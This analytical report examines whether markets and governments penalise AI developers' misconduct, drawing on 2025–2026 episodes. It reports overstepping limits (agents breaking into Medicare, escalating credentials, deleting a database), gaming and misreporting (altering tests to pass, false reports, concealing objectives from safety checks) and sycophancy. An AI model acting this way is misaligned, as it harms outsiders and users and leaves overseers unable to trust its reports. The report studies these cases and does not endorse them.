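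A developer can also lose goodwill over its limits less dramatically. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still brought up the refusals repeatedly.

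Claude's capability didn't prevent the penalty, but it kept the government interested in Anthropic's models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks the White House was discussing it with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The government was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time. This looks like compensation, since officials still held the dispute against Anthropic but wanted the model anyway.

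### The 19-day switch-off

The government then restricted Anthropic again, this time as a regulator. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, reportedly for 19 days, because it saw no other way to comply. It kept its less powerful models running.

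The government cited national security but didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak a model, or get around its safeguards (MeriTalk quotes its statement). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

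Two weeks later, Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Only Fable 5 was therefore unavailable to everyone for the full 19 days, one day longer than the controls lasted.

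The binding order to Anthropic may not have been just more punishment for the Pentagon dispute. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Both cases involved a developer's newest and most powerful models. But Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, so politics may have affected how harshly the government acted.

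This is evidence against a shield in the regulator's case. A jailbreak matters more when the model can do more damage, so officials would have little reason to restrict a weak model with the same flaw. That would make d negative in the shield formula. However, a flaw in a model's safeguards isn't obviously misconduct, and officials might treat a dishonest company differently.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

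The Australian case did involve a model misbehaving, and the government was the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

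OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay, though he said the direct effects were minor. The agent's misbehavior might have been an accident, but the delay in reporting it looked like a failure of integrity.

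The government may have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

It is unclear whether Australia has cancelled any contract with OpenAI or changed any rule because of the breach. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. Any general rules that result would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so they could burden OpenAI no more than companies that had no part in its misconduct.

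### Which factor best predicts the outcome?

The table compares six episodes by how capable the developer's models were, how much the government depended on them, and how well the government and the developer got along. The ratings are rough judgments, especially those for dependence.

| Episode | Capability | Dependence | Political relations | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | High | Low | Mixed | Two deals, after GSA hesitated |
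| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | High (fourth in Arena in April) | Low | Good | Wider military use |
| Anthropic's refusal, February 2026 | Highest (first in Arena in April) | High | Bad | Designation and attempted boycott |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Highest | Moderate | Strained | Export controls for 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | High | Moderate | Fairly good | Request to limit access |
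| OpenAI's Medicare breach, disclosed September 2026 | High | Unclear | Strained by the delay | Public criticism and planned rules |

Capability is a poor predictor of which developers keep a government's business. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in the spring and got the harshest treatment, while Grok ranked lower and won more military work. The two June episodes suggest that capability is a better predictor of which models the government restricts.

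A government's dependence on a supplier seems to affect how quickly it acts more than whether it acts. Trump told agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, presumably because it couldn't replace Claude right away. The government's dependence also protected Anthropic less than a private customer's would have, because only the government could threaten to seize Claude under the Defense Production Act.

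Political relations fit the American purchases better than the other explanations do, but Musk fell out publicly with Trump in June 2025, a month before the Pentagon announced xAI's award. Officials may have chosen xAI before the quarrel, or the quarrel may not have mattered to the people handling contracts. The White House's reported push for Grok that August is better evidence that political support helped xAI recover from a scandal.

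A simpler explanation fits nearly as well, which is that xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic didn't. A government that cared only about getting what it asked for would have treated both companies much as this one did, at least until it added the designation. The company with good relations was also the one that accepted the terms, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Six episodes are far too few to settle this. Even if each factor were simply high or low, there would be eight combinations, and the table covers only some of them. Five of the six episodes involve the same US administration, so they aren't independent. Only Grok's two scandals and the Medicare breach clearly involved a model behaving badly, and no government in the table faced similar misconduct from both a leading developer and a mediocre one.

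A change of administration would be a better test. If a new president inherited the same suppliers and contract terms, political relations would change while the models stayed the same. If the Pentagon then started using Claude again, that would suggest that politics had kept it out.

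## Do investors and insurers put a price on misconduct?

Companies' shares tend to fall after AI failures, but share prices are a poor measure of how investors reacted to the scandals of 2026, because most of the developers involved were not publicly traded when the news broke. Insurers have reacted more visibly, with a growing number refusing to cover losses from AI, apparently regardless of which company made the model.

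Investors and insurers have a financial reason to care about misconduct, even if they don't disapprove of it. Shareholders can lose money if customers leave, regulators step in or victims sue, and an insurer may have to pay those victims. A developer's share price therefore partly reflects how investors expect others to react to its misconduct. If they expect customers to stay and courts to take no action, the price should barely move, even if the misconduct was serious.

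### How an event study works

Shares rise and fall every day for reasons unrelated to scandals. Researchers use an event study to estimate how much of a fall is unusual. They choose an event window, the day or days around the news, and then use an earlier period to work out how closely the share normally follows the market. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) gives the example of the 120 days before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026) uses trading days 250 to 30 before it, which leaves a gap in case the news leaked early. The usual formula is

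expected return = α + β × market return

where α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it responds when the market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns for every day in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. A scandal breaks on a day when the market falls by 1%, so the developer's shares should fall by 1.2%. They actually fall by 4%, from $100 to $96, so the abnormal return is −2.8%.

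The researcher then has to check whether a fall that size is rare. If the share's daily abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about 95% of ordinary days fall within 2.9 points of zero. The 2.8% fall on the day of the scandal is just inside that range, so it could have been an ordinary bad day. For a company worth $3 trillion, that fall is $84 billion, so a study of one very large company could miss a penalty of that size.

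Averaging over many events helps because unrelated ups and downs tend to cancel out. With 120 separate events and the same daily noise, the standard error of the average would be about 0.14 percentage points, small enough to detect an average loss of 0.3%.

The choice of benchmark also affects how large a company's excess loss appears. On the morning of 24 November 2026, in Anthropic's first week on the stock market, its shares were down 9%, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8% (Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Anthropic's excess loss was about one percentage point measured against those two companies, but would be 7.5 points measured against a hypothetical market that fell by 1.5%.

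Neither comparison is very reliable. Anthropic had completed only three days of trading, far too few to estimate β. CoreWeave and Nebius depend on demand from AI developers, so bad news about Anthropic could have pulled their shares down and made Anthropic's own fall look normal. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) discusses this sort of problem in shareholder lawsuits.

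Even a clear abnormal return doesn't prove that the scandal caused the fall. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* calls abnormal returns descriptive and explains that a causal claim needs further assumptions. The most important assumption here is that nothing else happened to the company that day, which was rarely true for AI developers in 2026.

### What AI failures cost companies

The broadest evidence on AI comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), which studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. But a service failure is not necessarily misconduct, so investors may mostly have been reacting to weak products.

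*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21.04% at five American firms, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. With only five firms, one large loss can dominate the average. For example, if one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would also be 21%. The firms with incidents had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons.

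Data breaches are a better guide to the likely size of a penalty, because researchers have many more of them to study. Cyber incidents cost listed companies an average of just under 1% of their value. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found larger losses at companies that society expects to protect people's privacy. By analogy, a developer known for safety might lose more after a break-in than one without that reputation. Carmakers suffered a similar penalty for a good reputation after recalls. The developer's penalty would depend on its image, not its place in the rankings.

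Many studies of AI incidents also can't separate the company that made a model from the company that used it. A bank whose chatbot misleads customers may suffer while the model's developer goes unnoticed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) labels the organizations that provided or deployed each system in 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, drawn from three public databases. Researchers could combine those labels with share prices to measure the developer's loss separately from its customer's.

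Investors pay attention to what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that tend to move with AI outperformed others by more around major model releases, although much of their advantage built up at other times. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of announcements about AI agents, the sharpest share price falls in February 2026 were among companies whose revenue the agents most threatened. If news of misconduct moves prices less than news about AI's capabilities does, it is unlikely to be because investors know too little about AI.

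### Bard and Gemini

A fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how hard it is to tell investors' disapproval of misconduct from their doubts about capability. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in one day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion, while the American stock market fell by about 1%.

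A year later, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, including German soldiers from the Second World War who weren't white. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on 26 February, the second trading day after the pause, while the overall market hardly moved.

The Bard error was embarrassing but not a conduct scandal. Investors had a good commercial reason to worry, because Microsoft had presented an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google looked as if it might lose its most profitable business. The Gemini episode was closer to a conduct scandal, since critics accused Google of building its politics into the model. But it also suggested that Google couldn't test a product properly before releasing it, so an investor with no view on the politics could still have had a reason to sell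 the shares.

Google's shares fell more after the simple mistake, which fits the idea that investors care more about capability than misconduct. Two events can't establish that, particularly when one came a day after a rival's launch. Rivals' share prices would be a useful check, because they should have risen if investors thought Google was falling behind, and fallen along with Google's if investors feared new rules about biased models.

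### Why the incidents of 2026 left few traces

xAI was still a private company when Grok produced sexualised images in January 2026, and SpaceX, which then absorbed it, went public only in June. OpenAI was private when it signed its Pentagon deal and when the news of its Hugging Face break-in came out. Anthropic was private when it disclosed its own break-ins. Of the four developers that disclosed break-ins from July to September, only Meta and Google's parent had shares that the public could sell in response.

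Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious loss of AI customers might not measurably move their shares. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but its shares are an equally poor guide to OpenAI's misconduct. If a stake made up 5% of an investor's value, a scandal that wiped out a fifth of the stake's value would lower the investor's share price by only 1%.

SpaceX's share price can now react to Grok scandals, but it also reacts to unrelated events. Kharazian writes that markets "punished" SpaceXAI after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. He thinks the fall may have been excessive, since he saw no evidence that businesses would stop buying the company's products under a different government. The shares also cover rockets and satellites, for which the government is a major customer.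 An event study of a Grok scandal that broke that week would also have picked up the effect of the election.

### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October to go public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows more directly how a leading developer presents misconduct to investors. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

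Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company warned them about. A long list of disclosed risks therefore doesn't show that investors were worried.

Anthropic gives investors some warnings that are remarkable for a company selling shares. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how aligned they are. It also warns that misaligned models could damage its code and safety research, since its models now do a growing share of both (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

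Anthropic also described the summer's break-ins. Mills reports that in one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. It said customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning links Anthropic's conduct to its sales, though that conduct was a refusal that many people admired.

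The filing is less clear about how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Mills notes that the company says its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. If he is right, the company may have expected investors to see safety spending as a cost rather than a reason to buy shares.

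At least one analyst, Rolfes, saw a commercial case for better alignment. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes calls misbehaving models "a real investment risk" that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes treats this as an operational problem that grows as agents get more freedom. Someone who shares that view would pay for better alignment to avoid losses, without judging the company morally.

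### Did investors buy anyway?

By 12 November, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). By the 16th, they had ordered nearly seven times as many, a faster pace than for SpaceX's offering (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*). Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

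The order book overstates investor demand. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that the orders were nonbinding and padded. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of its order has good reason to ask for $600 million.

Trading since then has been erratic. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and were below $83 five days later. They rose 10.98% on 4 December to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), so they must have closed at about $82.79 the day before.

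A penalty for misconduct could easily go unnoticed among movements that large. If the summer's break-ins had cost Anthropic 0.9% of its value, about what a typical cyber incident costs, the loss would have been more than $13 billion but only 75 cents a share. Anthropic priced its shares $5 above the top of its price range, so investors could have subtracted 75 cents for misconduct without anyone noticing.

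The doubters Krudy quotes gave other reasons for caution. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or Anthropic's protection from competitors. The investor Ken Fisher advised against buying any company's shares so soon after it went public. When the share price fell in the first week, Moadel suggested two possible causes, a new Nvidia-backed rival and an analyst's warning. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described weak enthusiasm for AI shares in general.

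Earlier fundraising follows the same pattern. xAI announced a $20 billion round on 6 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's images, though its investors had probably committed before then. SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, raised $75 billion in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion about three months after the Pentagon designated it a security risk (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

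Anthropic's valuation then rose by about 55% in the six months before its offering, a period in which it disclosed its break-ins and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, which gave investors a strong reason to buy even if these events concerned them. Investors seem more likely to have accepted the problems because of the revenue than to have disregarded them, but fundraising totals can't rule out either explanation.

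### Insurers are pulling back

Insurers can put a price on misconduct more directly than shareholders can, because they charge each customer according to its expected losses. So far, many have preferred to avoid the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing in August to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property, and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in professional work (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

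Most policies didn't mention AI as of September, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. That doesn't mean they cover it. If an agent deletes a client's records, the insurer and the customer may disagree about whether that was a cyber incident, a professional mistake or neither. Broad exclusions also cause disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that companies now use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants, so an exclusion for any loss connected with AI could reach ordinary claims. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

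A blanket exclusion gives companies no new reason to prefer a well-behaved developer, because they lose cover whether they use Claude, Grok or a model that has never caused an incident.

Insurers would put a price on misconduct if their premiums depended on which AI model a customer used. Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss with one developer's model and a 2% chance with another's. The expected losses are $5,000 and $10,000, so an insurer should charge at least $5,000 more for the second model. A buyer would then pay more to use the riskier model, even if they had never heard of either developer's scandals. Liability insurance would also make buyers pay for some harm to outsiders that they could otherwise ignore.

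It is unclear whether any insurer puts a price on misconduct yet. Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, but developers replace their models every few months. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with better evidence, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also says that standard cybersecurity controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in these claims, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't judge the risk from the security checks they already use.

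Insurance designed for agents might produce the missing data. Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, raised $10 million in October to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). An insurer that monitors thousands of agents could compare how often each developer's models attempt harmful actions. It could also find out whether more capable models cost less to insure. They may make fewer mistakes, but a model that can break into computer systems can also cause much larger losses, so the top-ranked model might cost more.

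Insurers can't put a price on the worst outcomes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders wouldn't pay for most of the damage either, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, who would bear the rest of the cost.

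## Does the market reward alignment, or only what customers can see?

Shareholders and insurers would pay for only part of the harm that a badly behaved model can do, and customers would also bear only part of it. Customers reward alignment when it improves their own work. They have less reason to pay for good behavior they can't check, and even less to pay for protecting strangers.

### Three parts of alignment

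Buyers can see some of a model's behavior, such as whether it follows instructions and leaves files alone. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin noticed, complained in public and could have switched to a competitor. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to keep customers' test databases separate from their live ones.

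Other behavior is hidden from buyers, who see only the result. For example, an agent asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might alter the tests and report success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. A customer would struggle to detect that difference from the finished work.

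Finally, a model can harm people who neither buy nor sell it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. These were simulations, and the model often seemed to know it, but the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal was real. A customer whose agent finishes its task by harming outsiders may never hear about the victims.

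A single episode can include both misconduct that a customer notices immediately and misconduct that he discovers only by checking. Lemkin noticed at once that Replit's agent had deleted his data. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore it, and he learned that this was false only because he tried. Better records of what agents do would make more of their hidden behavior visible.

### Why buyers pay for some good behavior and not the rest

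Buyers pay for alignment they can see because they consider it part of a good product. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A developer that makes its model better at following instructions can expect to sell more of it, whether or not the developer cares about safety.

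Behavior that customers can't see is harder to sell. The economist George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a company would pay $100 a month for an agent that always reports its work honestly and $60 for one that sometimes fakes it. The company can't tell them apart and thinks half are honest, so it offers $80. If extra testing makes the honest agent cost $90 a month to provide, its developer loses $10 a month on each customer. The developer of the other agent, which costs $50 to provide, makes $30. Once the first developer stops offering the honest agent,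 buyers have no reason to offer more than $60.

If p is the proportion of honest agents, the honest developer breaks even when

60 + 40p = 90

so at least three quarters of agents would have to be honest. Even then the market wouldn't be stable. The owner of a used car is stuck with its quality, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend on testing, and any one developer could save $40 per customer by skipping it while still charging the same price.

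The argument is weaker when buyers deal with the same developer for years, because they will find out about some of the faking. Akerlof also pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licenses can help buyers who can't judge quality for themselves.

Better information wouldn't solve the problem of harm to outsiders, because the buyer may gain from that harm. Suppose an agent can finish a job by using a stranger's server without permission, which saves the customer $100 and costs the stranger $1,000. A customer who knows this and cares only about their own costs will prefer that agent to a more scrupulous one. The stranger's loss is an externality, like the harm to the women in Grok's pictures. Some customers care about outsiders, as those who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal showed, and others fear that their own servers will be used next, but neither group has to bear the stranger's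 $1,000 loss.

### The case that safety sells

Anthropic has long argued that commercial competition can improve safety through what it calls a "race to the top", in which a developer wins customers by building safer models and its rivals have to match it to win them back. The company writes in its statement of values that "the market agrees". Its president, Daniela Amodei, told a *Wired* event in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's published crash tests.

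Rivals copied Anthropic at first. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for holding back models until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within about eight months. Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in the number of paying American businesses, which at least shows that its reputation for caution hasn't deterred many of them.

Regulated companies have particular reasons to want predictable models. In guidance issued in 2011, American banking supervisors told banks to test the models they rely on, including those they buy. A bank that uses AI to review loan applications has to explain its decisions to a supervisor, and it can't do that if the model treats identical applicants differently. A developer that makes its model more consistent can therefore charge the bank more.

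Suppliers evidently expect this demand to grow. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop the list of business risks published with it, and other partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. Some of these partners sell protection against the risks on the list, so their interest is only indirect evidence of what buyers want.

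Anthropic's growth is also weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because demand for its coding tools probably explains most of it. Separating the two explanations would require a period in which one developer had the best coding model and another had the best-behaved one.

Alignment and coding ability may also overlap. An agent that sticks to its instructions and doesn't break unrelated code is both better aligned and better at programming. Some of what businesses spend on coding ability may therefore be payment for visible alignment. If so, Anthropic is right that competition improves visible alignment, but this doesn't mean that anyone pays for honesty they can't observe.

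However, the July *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. This is what one would expect if developers lose customers to rivals by pausing and win few by pledging to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

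### The case that users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear, that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Users had posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). It had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. That weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy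 and released the update anyway.

Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. OpenAI gave users what they rated highly, which made the model less honest. But the public objected once the flattery became obvious, and OpenAI responded within days. Milder flattery might have kept the high ratings without drawing complaints.

Experiments suggest that this danger is real. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The models that developers train on people's preferences to score answers sometimes did the same.

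*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined advice about personal conflicts and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

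In those experiments, the sycophantic model harmed its users in ways they didn't notice, and it also harmed the person they were quarrelling with, who never chose to use it. A developer that used high user ratings to sell advice would therefore have a reason to make its product worse for both people. But the participants reported what they thought and intended, so the study can't show how many would pay for flattery over several months.

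Some evidence comes from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many people protested that the company restored the old model for subscribers within days. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but people also missed GPT-4o's warmth and were used to its style. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI, though free users could no longer use it. A small group evidently felt strongly about the old model, while most people used ChatGPT's default model.

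Flattery should be less profitable when customers can check the answer. A programmer who is told that broken code is excellent will discover the mistake when the code runs, but someone asking whether to leave a partner has no such test. Commercial pressure to flatter may therefore be stronger for consumer chatbots than for coding agents. Sycophancy remains a problem, and Gray Swan recorded a rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026.

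### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that October because of behavior that many customers wouldn't have noticed. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done.

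An agent that exceeds its authority creates a worse problem if it also leaves this out of its report. The customer can correct the damage when the agent reports it accurately, but otherwise may not find out until much later.

Consumers don't seem to have been the reason for the delay, since Jackson describes users immediately promising to switch to Anthropic because of it. Business customers are a more plausible influence. Many had given their agents less freedom after the summer's break-ins, and GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it could handle more work without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Companies would have had little use for that ability if they didn't trust the model to stay within its limits.

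The government had less formal power over the decision than the timing suggests. OpenAI signed a White House safety accord the day after the news broke, but the accord is voluntary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials also have a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models, and that they have kept this process private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone in government had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI still had reason to avoid another confrontation, because Australia's prime minister was complaining that month about the Medicare breach.

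Liability could have mattered too. OpenAI already faced lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged users to harm themselves. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra and the agent had caused serious damage, victims could have used OpenAI's test results to argue that the company knew the risk.

The role of staff is the hardest to judge from outside. Jain's team ran or oversaw the tests, and Jackson thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe the technology is dangerous. He also considers the cynical explanation that OpenAI wanted to make its models sound powerful, but notes that investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems, so the announcement was an odd way to impress them. The available evidence doesn't identify a single motive, and several probably contributed.

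The timing also made it relatively easy for OpenAI to be cautious. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It planned to reuse the base model for later versions, which saved much of the work. By 17 November Gray Swan had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

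OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the time, or $6.7 billion in seven weeks. If the missing model had reduced the seven-week figure by 2%, the delay would have cost about $135 million. The 2% is invented, and the loss could be larger if some customers moved to Anthropic for good. OpenAI also lost the chance to present the model at its developer conference on 29 September.

The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up sales over hidden behavior, though its standard for doing so may not be strict. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra even though the AI Security Institute had just found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

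### Can anyone rank conduct?

If buyers could compare developers' conduct as easily as their test scores, they could pay more for products from developers that behave better. The best-known attempt to make conduct comparable is the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades nine companies from A+ to F. For the July edition, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection and serious incidents. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

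The table compares the scores with the percentage of American businesses in Ramp's payment data that pay each company. A dash means there is no figure.

| Company | Safety score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Businesses paying it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 44.8% (October) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 40.6% (October) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 4.7% (February) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | – |
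| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | – |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | 0.65 | F | 6.3% (October) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.3% (September) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.2% (September) |

Among the six companies with both figures, the two orders are the same except that Google and SpaceXAI swap places. The rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders. Google's figure leaves out businesses that get Gemini free with their office software. The match is worse among consumers, because ChatGPT has far more users than Claude.

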